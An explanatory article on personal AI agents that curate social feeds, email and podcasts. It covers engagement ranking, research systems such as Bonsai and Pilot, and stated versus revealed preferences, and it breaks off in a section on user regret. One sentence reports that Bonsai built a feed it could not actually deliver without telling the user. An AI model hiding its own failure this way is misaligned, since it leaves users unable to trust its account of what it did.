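# Personal AI agents that filter feeds, messages and subscriptions

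## What a personal curation agent is

A personal curation agent is an AI system that selects, hides, orders, summarises or acts on incoming material for one person, following that person's instructions. The material may be social media posts, emails, private messages, meeting invitations or podcast episodes. People have used software to sort such material since the 1980s, mostly with rules and keywords. Newer systems use language models, which are AI systems trained on text, to read a post or message and judge it against an instruction in plain words.

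Marta, an invented user, buys medicines for a hospital. On an ordinary day she receives 400 posts, 120 emails, 6 meeting invitations and 10 podcast episodes. At ten seconds a post and thirty seconds an email, the reading would take her more than two hours, and ten forty-minute episodes would add nearly seven. She cannot take all of it in, so some selection happens whether or not she arranges it. The platform's ranking system already does most of the selecting for posts.

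### How an ordinary feed comes together

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages that feeds on the large platforms typically share. The system first fetches candidate posts using quick methods that need little computation. A more computationally demanding model then scores each candidate, usually by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, sometimes combined with survey results and policy checks. Finally, the system adjusts the order, for example to separate similar posts.

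X, formerly Twitter, for example, released the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and X (2026) describes the feed's stages in the notes to its May update. The feed draws on recent posts by accounts the user follows and on posts from the rest of the platform. To search the rest, a model turns the user's history and every post into separate lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that are by blocked authors or contain muted keywords.

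For each post that remains, a second model predicts the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, sharing, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

with positive weights for actions such as a like and negative ones for actions such as a block. This is engagement ranking: ordering posts by how likely the user is to click, watch, like, share or reply. X's model scores every post without reference to the other candidates, so variety has to come in afterwards, when the system lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. It then sorts the posts, keeps the top of the list and makes a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts.

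Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a block −20. For a post quarrelling about a government minister, the model estimates that Marta has a 5% chance of liking, 8% of replying and 0.5% of blocking, so the post scores 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.35. For a small wholesaler's notice that an antibiotic is running low, the chances are 6%, 1% and 0.05%, so the score is 0.06 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.10. The quarrel therefore ranks above the notice. Only the notice is relevant to Marta's work, but that affects the scores only to the extent that her past clicks reflect it.

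A conventional recommender can do well with little information about what a post means. As Lazar and colleagues explain, it infers what an item is like from how large numbers of people react to it, and what a user is like by comparing that user's past reactions with everyone else's. Its quality drops sharply without constant logging of clicks and viewing time. Using a language model does not by itself change this. X adapted its ranking model from Grok-1, a language model, but the ranking model takes the user's engagement history as input and still outputs engagement probabilities.

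### What changes when a language model reads the posts

Marta could instead write down what she wants: anything about medicine shortages, even from tiny accounts; no party politics unless it changes what the hospital may buy; and every post by her sister. A language model can compare the wholesaler's notice with the first wish and score it highly even if it never uses the word "shortage" and nobody has liked it yet. Lazar and colleagues compare this to hiring a human assistant, who can follow a direct instruction at once, whereas a conventional feed needs long "training by scrolling". Marta could also ask why a post appeared and correct the wish behind it, though the explanation may not match exactly how the model reached its score.

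A personal curation agent can be built around a language model (LM) in two ways. In an "LM-assisted" recommender, the conventional pipeline stays in place and the language model only classifies posts and scores how well they fit the user. In an "LM-agent" recommender, the language model runs the process, deciding when to look for more material, which tools to call and when to update its profile of the user. Such an agent might check a regulator's bulletin and two trade forums as well as the user's social accounts, then return one digest. Either design needs four parts: a record of preferences that the user can inspect and correct, a record of what the user has already seen, a supply of candidate items, and a model that uses all three to rank the candidates. *Bonsai* (2025), a research system for social feeds, has a similar division into planning, sourcing, curating and ranking.

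Lazar and colleagues argue for a design they did not build or test. Their case is stronger for scoring posts than for fetching them. They cite work in which preference profiles written in ordinary language performed about as well as matrix factorisation, a standard technique for inferring tastes from past ratings. They concede that language models cost more to run than recommenders that engineers have refined over two decades, and suggest having a light model draw up a shortlist for a stronger one to rank. Fetching is harder to replace, because even a model that reads well has to find the wholesaler's notice among millions of posts, and somebody must maintain an index to make that possible.

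### Earlier attempts

People wanted personal curation agents long before they had the technology to build them. *Semi-Structured Messages are Surprisingly Useful for Computer-Supported Coordination*, by Malone, Grant and colleagues (1986), describes the Information Lens, a mail system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the group presented again in *Intelligent Information-Sharing Systems* (1987). Senders chose a template, such as "meeting announcement" or "action request", and filled in its fields. Recipients wrote rules that used those fields. A rule could move action requests due today or tomorrow to "Urgent", or delete meeting announcements for any day but Tuesday. The group used templates because it judged software that could understand free text to be well beyond the state of the art. One of the group's own interviews describes a research administrator who threw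 away seminar brochures unless the title was intriguing or the brochure might serve as a model for new ones. Template fields could not capture whether a title was intriguing.

*Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) describes Tapestry, a system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that combined email, newswire stories and NetNews discussion groups into a single stream. Yes-or-no filters selected documents for each user, and a personal "appraiser" then prioritised them. The designers split the work this way because elaborate judgements on every incoming document would have overloaded the server. Tapestry also let readers draw on other people's judgement by requesting documents that particular people had replied to. Two years later, Pattie Maes of MIT published *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, which compared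 such software to a personal assistant. According to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University course notes on the article, Maes's agents learned by watching the user, from praise and correction, from explicit instructions and from other agents, and the four examples handled email, meetings, news, and books or music. NewT, the news agent, was limited to matching keywords, and Sheth's *A Learning Approach to Personalized Information Filtering* found that it served a user's more regular and predictable interests.

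### The five operations

A curation agent does some or all of five things: it gathers material, hides part of it, ranks the rest, summarises it, and acts on it. The table shows how each could work in Marta's day.

| | Feed (400 posts) | Inbox (120 emails) | Calendar (6 invitations) | Podcast queue (10 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collect posts from several platforms | Bring work and private mail into one list | Read each invitation beside existing appointments | Check subscriptions and look for relevant episodes elsewhere |
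| Hide | Leave out party politics | Keep old suppliers' newsletters out of view | Hold back invitations to optional briefings | Drop repeats and topics she has ruled out |
| Rank | Put shortage notices first | Put a supplier's deadline above a routine report | Mark which of two clashing meetings matters more | Put the episode on drug pricing first |
| Summarise | Turn forty posts on one story into a paragraph | Reduce a long thread to the decision she must make | State what a meeting is for and who will attend | Give the main points of an hour's talk |
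| Act | Mute an account | Draft or send a reply, archive, unsubscribe | Accept, decline or propose another time | Download an episode or cancel a subscription |

The operations differ in what they leave for Marta to check. Ranking removes nothing, but she will probably never see a post ranked 380th out of 400. When the agent hides an item, she learns of a mistake only if the agent keeps a list of what it hid or somebody asks why she never answered. A summary replaces the sender's words with new ones. An action affects other people, and a declined invitation or a sent reply may be awkward to take back.

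An agent can also recommend actions, which goes further than ranking but leaves the decision to the user. Maxims, an email agent from Maes's group, could prioritize messages and work out which to archive, forward or delete. MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* reported in 1995 that it showed its recommended action in an extra column beside the message. Checking a suggestion like this takes the user a glance.

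### How it differs from similar tools

The definition's three main conditions are that the material arrives without a separate request for each item, that the selection is for one person, and that the same person gives the instructions. Familiar tools tend to meet one or two of these conditions.

A platform's recommender is the closest thing to a personal curation agent. It gathers, hides and ranks items, with a different order for every user. Its method has roots in collaborative filtering, which *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) applied to online discussion groups on the principle that people who agreed about past articles will probably agree about new ones. But predicting what Marta will react to is different from following her instructions. On X she can mute a word or block an author, but the company sets the ranking weights, and the candidates are all posts on X. Maes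 drew a related distinction in the 1990s between a "user bot", which knows one user's interests and acts for that user, and a "task bot", which does generally useful work for everybody on a network.

Spam filters catch what nearly every recipient would call junk. A newsletter from a company that Marta no longer buys from is legitimate mail, so a spam filter should let it through, even though she may never want to see it again. The line between junk and mail that Marta doesn't want blurs when a filter learns from her corrections. It blurs further with Gmail's Priority Inbox, which predicts how important each message is to a particular user, though still largely from the user's behaviour rather than from stated preferences.

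Parental controls fail a different condition because the person who gives the instructions isn't the person whose content is filtered. If Marta sets her son's phone to hide violent videos, she is restricting what he sees. The same software would be a curation agent if she used it on her own phone. An employer's filter on staff email is also a restriction imposed by someone else.

A search engine runs a query when the user submits it, while a filter keeps applying a query to new items as they arrive. Tapestry was designed to do both. A user could search its archive for documents on mail filtering, refine the query if it returned too many, and then install the same query as a filter that delivered every new match to her mailbox.

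Chatbots differ from curation agents in much the same way, though more in how people use them than in how they work. Maes contrasted "direct manipulation", in which the user must start every task and monitor every event, with "indirect management", in which the software can also act unprompted. In the Tom's Guide article *I stopped doomscrolling for 48 Hours*, the writer stayed off news and social media for two days, then asked ChatGPT to act as "my personal news curator" and summarise what mattered. This was a one-off request, but if the writer had scheduled it for every morning, with lasting instructions about what to include, the same chatbot would have been doing a curation agent's job.

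### Borderline cases

A keyword mute list is a filter that a curation agent may use, but it isn't an agent itself, because nothing in it judges whether a post fits the purpose behind the rule. It does meet all three conditions, since it hides incoming posts, for one user, on that user's orders. It descends from the "kill file" of the Usenet discussion groups, in which readers listed subject lines or author names they never wanted to see again. Resnick and colleagues noted that such lists work poorly because computers of the time had trouble with synonyms, words of several meanings and context. If Marta mutes "strike" to avoid posts about a distant labour dispute, she also misses the notice of a strike at her own supplier's factory, while posts about a "walkout" still get through.

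A feed setting that accepts prompts has the opposite shortcoming. If a platform lets Marta type her wish into a box, a language model can judge which posts fit it, but the platform decides how much her wish counts. It may treat the wish as binding, or may add it to the weighted sum as one more term, which a high chance of a reply can outweigh. Such a setting is a platform-run control, a way for users to steer the platform's own ranking. It approaches a curation agent only to the extent that her instruction overrides that ranking when they conflict.

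Noscroll, a service covered in TechCrunch's *Meet Noscroll, an AI bot that does your doomscrolling for you*, sends users digests by text message and leaves their feeds unchanged. Users tell the bot in ordinary language which topics to follow and which to ignore, then approve or correct a sample digest. The bot draws on X, news sites, blogs, Reddit and other sources, and sends digests as often as the user likes, from several times a day to once a week. It is a curation agent by the definition, though a narrow one, because it gathers, selects and summarises material but does not answer messages. Every post is still on X, but a user who stops opening X won't see the posts that the digest omits.

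The hardest case is a tool that one person built for himself and left open to others. Meenan (2026) built *news-tldr.com* because he was tired of duplicates, sponsored posts and clickbait in news subscriptions. Its AI pipeline collects articles from left-wing and right-wing, domestic and foreign sources he chose, removes most of the repetition and puts the top news first. It publishes every hour and keeps 72 hours of articles. For Meenan, this is a curation agent. Visitors get a small newspaper with an automated editor, since Meenan chose the sources and the standard of importance. The only personalization is that the page, by default, leaves out what each visitor has already seen. But the code is free to copy, so Marta could run a version with her own sources and her own standard of importance, and that version would be her agent.

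## How a written request becomes a feed

Marta can write down her three wishes in a minute. To turn them into a feed, software has to select sources of posts, check each post against her words, and rank the results. *Bonsai*, which El Malki and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, does this for users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers supply feeds. It personalises a feed using stated preferences (what users say they want) rather than revealed ones (what their clicks suggest). Attie, a newer app covered in The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026), also builds feeds from plain-language requests.

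### Bonsai's four stages

In the planning stage, the user describes the feed in ordinary language. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o in the published version, turns the description into five to eight single-word search terms. It looks these up in a database of 1,277 existing feeds, 300 lists and 205 "starter packs", which are ready-made sets of accounts. It also drafts one list of things to include and another of things to limit. The user can edit all of this and mark wanted topics as "strongly preferred" or "preferred", and unwanted ones as "never" or "less often". For Marta, the draft might include a pharmacists' feed and a search for "shortage", and she could add the wholesaler's account by hand.

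In the next stage, sourcing, Bonsai fetches up to 100 posts from each source from the past 96 hours, then checks for new ones every 30 minutes. If none of Marta's sources carries a shortage notice, none will reach the model.

In the curating stage, the model reads each post's text and images and scores the post from 0 to 10 against the user's wishes. Strongly preferred material gets 8 to 10, and preferred material gets 5 to 7. Material the user hasn't mentioned gets 3 or 4, and material the user wants less often gets 1 or 2. Anything in the "never" category gets 0, and Bonsai drops it.

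The model also receives instructions that the user did not write. The prompt in the paper's appendix tells it to include posts on subjects the user didn't mention, because "The user wants a diverse feed that includes content beyond their specific preferences". Marta never asked for this. The designers chose it as the default, which is defensible because a narrow feed soon runs out of posts. If she wanted only posts about medicine shortages, she would have to rule out everything else explicitly, as a sample pet feed in the paper does by limiting "Non-pet-related posts".

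### Putting the posts in order

For the last stage, ranking, Bonsai orders the posts in three separate ways: by relevance score, by recency and by popularity, where

popularity = likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies

Other people's engagement therefore still counts, but the user decides how much. Bonsai offers four presets. "Focused" favours relevance, "Fresh" favours recency, "Trending" favours popularity, and "Balanced" weights all three equally.

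Bonsai merges the three orders with a weighted Borda count, a method borrowed from voting. Each post earns points for its position in each order. With three posts, the top post earns 2 points, the middle one 1 and the bottom one 0. Bonsai multiplies these points by the weight of that order, adds up each post's points across the three orders, and puts the post with the highest total first.

Suppose three posts pass curation for Marta. Post A is the wholesaler's shortage notice, which is two days old and has 4 likes and 1 repost, for a popularity of 7. Post B is a pharmacist's joke from an hour ago, with 20 likes, 2 reposts and 10 replies, for a popularity of 46. Post C is yesterday's news report on drug prices, with 60 likes, 15 reposts and 20 replies, for a popularity of 145. The weights in the table are listed in the order relevance, recency, popularity, and are illustrative, not Bonsai's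 presets.

| Post | Relevance points | Recency points | Popularity points | Total with weights 0.7/0.2/0.1 | Total with weights 0.2/0.2/0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shortage notice | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| B: joke | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C: report on prices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The first set of weights gives the order A, C, B, and the second gives C, B, A. The model gave each post the same scores in both cases, so a user can push the most relevant post to the bottom by choosing the wrong preset.

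A Borda count uses only each post's position in a ranking. Post C would earn the same 2 points with a popularity of 145 or 145,000, so a viral post can't dominate the feed. The drawback is that the count also ignores how far apart the scores are, so a post that scores 10 for relevance may rank only one place above a post that scores 4.

The published pseudocode adds up each post's weighted ranks and puts the lowest total first, which is equivalent to adding points. But it ranks relevance only among the posts that survive curation, while it ranks recency and popularity among all the posts it fetched. If 10 posts out of 100 survive, two of them can differ by at most 9 places in relevance but by as many as 99 in recency. With weights of 0.7 for relevance and 0.2 for recency, those gaps become 6.3 and 19.8, so recency could dominate a feed that the user had set to favour relevance. The effect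 is smaller when the model excludes few posts, which is likely because its instructions are lenient.

### What fifteen users made of it

El Malki and colleagues gave Bonsai to 15 Bluesky users, 14 of them academics, for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025, and interviewed each user at the start and the end. The participants built 36 feeds, of which 20 covered two or more topics and 15 had instructions to leave something out, such as "outrage-farming content". One participant had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky to avoid politics, without much success. With Bonsai, they could see researchers' posts about their work without their posts about politics. Another participant was relieved that liking or answering a post no longer affected what the feed showed next.

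The team asked seven annotators, none of them participants, to judge 60 posts each against the users' written instructions. They rated 70% of the posts as relevant or better, 16% as not relevant and 7% as posts that Bonsai should have excluded. At that last rate, a feed of 50 posts would contain three or four that the user had asked not to see. The paper reports no similar check of the posts that Bonsai left out, so it gives no rate of misses, meaning important items that a filter hides. Misses are the more worrying error for someone in Marta's job.

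Setting up a first feed was quick. One participant who had used older, rule-based feed-building tools estimated that five minutes with Bonsai replaced hours of work. Keeping a feed in good shape was harder. Four participants put in serious effort and found it worthwhile, while five made few changes and settled for what they had. The remaining six found that their first feed fell short and either stopped using it or built a different one. One participant who liked the results still complained, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control". Others could not tell which source a post had come from, so they did not know what to change.

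Bonsai could not meet some requests. One participant asked for posts by people living nearby, but Bonsai had no data on where accounts or posts came from. It produced a feed anyway, without making clear that it could not meet the request.

A study of this size can show that the design works, what kinds of wishes people write down and where they get stuck, but not how common each complaint would be among ordinary users. Without a comparison group, it also can't show that Bonsai is better than another feed. The complaints about effort are more telling than the praise, because academics who volunteer to test a feed builder are probably more willing than most people to write instructions for software.

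Eleven days is also too short to show whether people would keep using such a feed. Custom feeds can hold an audience. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) reports over 1,000 daily users for a Bluesky feed of scientific posts from each user's own network. But somebody else designed that feed, so its users avoid most of the work that Bonsai's participants disliked.

### Asking people what they want

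Much of that work is figuring out what to ask for. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the difficulty an "articulation gap", meaning that people want a feed of their own but do not foresee the choices it involves. Someone who asks for funny posts may not think to say whether political satire counts.

In one system, a language model interviews the user about what they want. It asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it and what qualities the posts should have, such as a neutral tone or a link to a source. After each answer, the user says how important that preference is. One participant wanted to know about events in "my community". The interviewer asked where that was, and the finished instructions specified northeast Ohio.

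The team tested the interview on 400 people in the United States. All of them first wrote a description of a feed in their own words. Half then took the interview, while the other half received written advice covering the same points and wrote a second description on their own. Each participant then compared the feeds that the two descriptions produced. The interview helped, as 48% of those who took it preferred the resulting feed, 29% preferred the feed from their original description and 23% had no preference. The written advice made little difference, with 33% of that group preferring the second feed, 28% preferring the first and 37% having no preference.

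The interview feeds did modestly better. Participants liked 56% of the posts in them and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% for the feeds from their first descriptions. They may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it. On the other hand, people who had taken the interview rated the posts from their first descriptions lower than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the questions made them more exacting. The study lasted a single session, so it can't show whether people would still want the same feed a month later.

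More detail sometimes made a feed worse. A participant who wanted Star Wars posts got more of them from the short description than from the long one. The system could search only a fixed collection of up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, which may have included few about Star Wars. The extra preferences in the long description also diluted the one that mattered most. Other participants found the feeds built from their interviews repetitive. The interviewer had no information about the available posts, so it could encourage people to describe a feed that the collection could not fill.

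Popowski and colleagues also separate two judgements that Bonsai combines in one score. Their system first checks whether a post is relevant, using a broad standard, and only then rates its quality. They found that when a single prompt handled both topic and quality, posts on a forbidden topic could still score well because they had the right tone. Bonsai tries to prevent the same mistake by instructing its model to check the exclusions first.

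### Examples, rules, buttons and sliders

People can also state their wishes in ways other than a written description. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 non-programmers to build personal moderation filters by labelling example posts, writing rules and prompting a language model. Prompting performed best, but participants preferred different starting methods in different situations. One Bonsai user's experience illustrates why. This user kept seeing posts that promoted some tool or other, but could not define what was wrong with them and so could not write an instruction to remove them. The user could have labelled a few of the posts without defining the problem.

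With all three methods, people had trouble improving a filter they had already made. Some of Wang and colleagues' participants mixed the methods by putting example posts into their prompts or writing prompts that looked like rules.

A teachable agent is designed for this kind of mixing. The user picks out a post, says which feature of it matters, looks at what the agent selects next and corrects its mistakes. A "like" on the wholesaler's notice could mean that Marta wants more from that wholesaler, more about antibiotics or more about shortages, and a teachable agent lets her say which. This is more work than pressing a button, but she can do it while reading the post.

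*Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) combined several of these methods in one Bluesky app. Seven people tried an early version, and ten compared three layers of controls in a later one. The simplest layer had buttons on each post for requesting more or less like it. The middle layer added keyword and author filters, a box for plain-language requests and a visible list of the user's rules. The fullest layer added matching by meaning, numerical weights, explanations of why a post appeared, and a history for undoing changes. It also put small labels on each post so users could point to the topic or keyword they meant, much as they would with a teachable agent.

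The language model has a smaller job in Pilot than in Bonsai. It tags posts with topics and turns requests into rules that the user must approve. A fixed formula then does the ranking:

priority = W − g × ln(2 + age in hours)

Here W is the sum of the weights the user has given to the post's features, and g sets how quickly a post sinks as it ages. On the "Balanced" setting, where g is 1.8, a one-hour-old post with no matching features has a priority of about −2.0, and a 46-hour-old shortage notice starts at about −7.0. Marta would have to give shortages a weight of 5 to bring the notice level with the newer post. On the "Timeless" setting, g is 0.5 and the gap is only 1.4, so a weight of 2 would be more than enough. A user can trace a post's position to particular rules and numbers, which is harder when a language model has produced the score.

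The buttons recorded that a user disliked a post but not why. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they could not read, and the system inferred a dislike of art and design. With keywords, people had a reason in mind but no word that captured it. A participant who asked for academic papers received a rule for the keyword "academic", which few paper announcements contain. The labels on posts helped most with both problems.

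Four of the ten participants found a layer with fewer controls more demanding than one with more, mostly because mistakes were harder to understand and fix. But the number who said the controls got in the way of reading rose from one with the simplest layer to three with the middle one and five with the fullest. With the fullest layer, nine participants used the buttons on posts and only four wrote a plain-language request. Most set a general direction with the broader controls and made small corrections as they read.

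However, quick corrections accumulate. One participant expected that pressing buttons would gradually spoil the feed, which would then need a repair session every couple of days. Goyal and colleagues call the work of clearing out rules that no longer match what the user wants "preference debt". They observed each person for only about 75 minutes, so participants predicted this problem but the researchers didn't measure it. The prediction is still plausible. If Marta mutes a supplier during a dispute and forgets to unmute it, she will miss its shortage notices for as long as the rule lasts.

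MySky, which Stray and DiResta described in New_ Public in September 2026, has sliders, and over 60,000 people use it every day. People can use a slider without having to find words for what they want, and its position shows the current setting. But its designer chooses what it measures, and the user has to judge how far to move it. Pilot's participants disagreed about the same trade-off when they set numerical weights. One complained that the choice of number was random and that the system should make it. Another missed the weights when they were gone, because pressing plus or minus was easier than thinking of a word. MySky's audience is thousands of times larger than Bonsai's group of testers, so such a feed can attract people. The size of the audience doesn't show how many of them move the sliders or get what they want by doing so.

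Pilot's controls did not let users set conditions on the feed as a whole. Six of the ten participants wanted more variety, more balance or a steady supply of unfamiliar posts, and one wanted about 10% of the feed to be chosen without regard to their instructions. The interview system could not balance a feed either, because both systems evaluate posts one at a time and a condition such as "no more than a third about politics" applies to the whole list. Meeting that condition would require another step that checks the list as it fills up, like the one X uses to lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.

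### Filters that block too much

Instructions to hide content are riskier than instructions to show it. When a Pilot participant excluded a dietary term by keyword, the whole feed emptied because useful posts mentioned the word in passing. Matching the rule by meaning brought the posts back. When matching by meaning, Goyal and colleagues require a closer match to hide a post than to promote one. They reason that users will see an irrelevant post and can correct the rule, but won't notice a missing one.

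Language models make a subtler version of this mistake when they apply a specific dislike to harmless, related material. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this "over-association" in *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration*. A user who objects to marketing that plays on people's anxieties may lose educational posts as well. Similarly, Marta's instruction "no party politics" could lead a filter to hide news she needs, such as a minister's announcement of new import rules for medicines.

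The filter divides the work among several AI agents and examines images as well as text. Before hiding a post, it checks what the post contains, so that a loose association isn't enough to block it. It also keeps a record of the user's preferences that the user can adjust piece by piece, so that a new instruction doesn't erase older, more specific ones.

The team tested the filter on 473 posts chosen to be confusing. It cut the rate of wrongly blocked harmless posts by 74.3%, so if an older filter hid 40 of every 100 harmless posts, this one would hide about 10. On F1, a measure that falls both when a filter blocks harmless posts and when it lets unwanted ones through, the system scored nearly twice as high as filters that read only text. Because the posts were chosen to be difficult, these results don't show how many mistakes the filter would make in an ordinary feed. The team also ran a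 seven-day trial with 19 people, who reported a better understanding of the filtering, more control and less fear of missing out, though these reports don't show whether they actually missed less.

### Cost and delay

If a Bonsai user chose 20 sources, GPT-4o could have to read 2,000 posts to build the first version of the feed, and the system would then look for more every half hour. *Bonsai* concludes that a large platform is unlikely to adopt the design directly, because so many calls to a large model would be slow and expensive. Popowski and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge at least 10,000 posts for each feed, which took up to five minutes. That is acceptable in an experiment but far too long for someone who has just opened an app.

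The amount of computation grows quickly because a judgement made for one user is of little use to another. Marta wants the shortage notice and her neighbour doesn't, so a model has to read it once for each of them. With 1,000 users and 100,000 new posts a day, judging every post for every user would take 100 million readings a day.

Recommenders that rely on likes avoid this expense. *Serving the For You feed* (Willison, 2026) describes one example, a Bluesky feed with around 72,000 users that runs on a single gaming PC in its creator's living room. Like other collaborative filters, though, the feed has little basis for recommending a new notice that nobody has liked yet.

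The usual compromise is to screen posts with a method that needs less computation before the large model reads any. A small model can turn each post, once for all users, into an embedding, a list of numbers like those X uses to find candidates. The computer then compares these lists with one made from each user's written request, which takes very little computation. If the large model reads only the 100 closest matches for each of the 1,000 users, the 100 million readings fall to 100,000. Popowski and colleagues propose this kind of search for their first step, which caused most of the delay, and suggest training smaller models on users' preferences for the second. A small classifier could also do the screening by sorting posts into categories such as "possibly relevant" and "irrelevant".

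Another way to reduce model calls is to reuse the model's output. Pilot uses GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to give each post up to five topic tags, which it stores for a week. When a user changes a rule, the system reapplies the formula to a stored pool of up to 2,000 posts without calling the model again for each one. The feed therefore responds quickly, but the tags have to capture what the user cares about. For example, the tag "antibiotics" doesn't distinguish a shortage notice from a post about the history of antibiotics.

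Screening has a similar weakness, because the large model never receives the posts that the first step rejects. Suppose 20 posts in a day matter to Marta. If the screen lets 16 of them through and the large model keeps 15 of those, she misses five posts, four of them because of the screen. A more lenient screen reduces these losses but leaves more posts for the expensive model to process. The right setting depends on how much a missed post would matter to the user. A hospital buyer looking for shortage notices should accept a slower or more expensive feed than somebody looking for jokes.

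## Which of the user's wishes the agent should follow

Bonsai and similar systems take a written wish as given and try to fulfil it. But Marta's written wishes are only one sign of what she wants, and her behaviour sometimes contradicts them. She asked for no party politics, yet she often replies to arguments about ministers.

### Three kinds of preference

A stated preference is what a user says they want to see. It can be a broad value, a rule such as "no party politics", or a yes or no to a single post. A revealed preference is what the user seems to want, judging by their clicks and viewing time. A considered preference is what the user would want with enough information, time and self-control. Lazar and colleagues add a wider set of options to these conditions, because a click shows only a choice among the things the user happened to notice.

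Suppose five posts compete for three places in Marta's feed one evening.

| Post | By her clicks | By her stated wishes | By her considered preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel about a minister | Show | Hide | Hide |
| Wholesaler's shortage notice | Show | Show | Show |
| Her sister's holiday photo | Show | Show | Show |
| Prize draw that her sister shared | Hide | Show | Hide |
| Regulator's warning about forged medicine packs | Hide | Hide | Show |

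Marta asked for every post by her sister, forgetting that they include prize draws, which she always scrolls past. Here her clicks are a better guide than her words. She has never asked for or clicked on warnings about forgeries, because she doesn't know that any forgeries are in circulation. The last column can list her considered preferences only because the example is invented. In real life nobody, including the user, can observe these preferences, so an agent can only estimate them from what the user says and does.

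### The argument for stated wishes

The usual case for following what people say has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Clicks record impulse.
2. People often regret what they clicked.
3. People can say what they want.
4. So an agent should follow what they say.

The conclusion needs a further assumption. It could be that people's words reflect their considered preferences better than their clicks do, or that the agent works for Marta and so must follow her instruction whether or not it is wise. The first assumption would allow the agent to depart from a wish if it had good evidence that the wish was foolish, while the second would allow it only to advise her to change the wish.

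### What clicks record

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will move it. The paper's model of scrolling divides the user in the same way. "System 2" is the part of the user that looks ahead and recognizes when the user has had enough. "System 1" reacts only to the post on the screen, and if the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without deciding to.

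In the model, a post is worth v on average while system 2 is still interested, and viewing it costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each post, system 2 stays interested with probability q. System 1 pulls the user on to another post with probability p, which the authors call the content's "moreishness". On average, then:

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

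The first term in each line covers the posts the user wanted, and the second covers those viewed after the user would rather have stopped. Let v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user views 10 posts and gains 5. If p rises to 0.8, the user views 14 posts but gains only 1. At p = 5/6, the user views 15 posts and gains nothing, and above that the user stops visiting. If the platform instead kept p at zero and raised q to 14/15 by finding posts that held system 2's interest for longer, the user would gain 7.5 from viewing 15 posts, so session length alone can't distinguish the two 15-post cases.

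The platform in this model wants its users to be happy, so its mistake comes from misreading their behaviour, not from greed. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a browser plug-in that re-ranked posts by the user's activity would make the same mistake. So would a curation agent that learned only from clicks. But the model doesn't show how often behaviour misleads, only that it can, and it assumes that system 2's preferences are the real ones. It also allows for posts that are worthwhile and still make users want more.

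Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 for a study led from Stanford University, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A browser extension collected their "For You" feed and the posts by accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values in each post. The team then compared each person's ranking of the values with the values' ranking in the posts. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

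People on X had chosen to follow accounts that suited their values, and posts from those accounts scored 0.30 on average for fit with those values. X's ranking then tended to favour the posts that suited them less. The values that made one of those posts more likely to reach the "For You" feed scored −0.15. This second score was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

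Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with scores from 0.22 to 0.41 across the two parties, but replies scored only −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

So the premise about impulse fits replies much better than likes and reposts. The university's own summary, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstates the finding when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. The evidence about replies is also limited. The study covered 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, of which an estimated 65 were replies, and the team did not test whether replying causes the mismatch. X has also changed since then. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait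 and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users that X now gives predicted replies a fifteenfold boost on friends' posts and that this cut rage bait by an order of magnitude.

Participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) deliberately liked posts, lingered on them or followed accounts to steer their feeds. One watched a long video to the end, then had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. An agent that learns from Marta's behaviour should therefore give more weight to the accounts she follows and the posts she shares than to the arguments she gets into.

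### How much people regret

A post can clash with someone's values without that person regretting having read it. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first 10 tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the 10 most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked of each tweet whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it.

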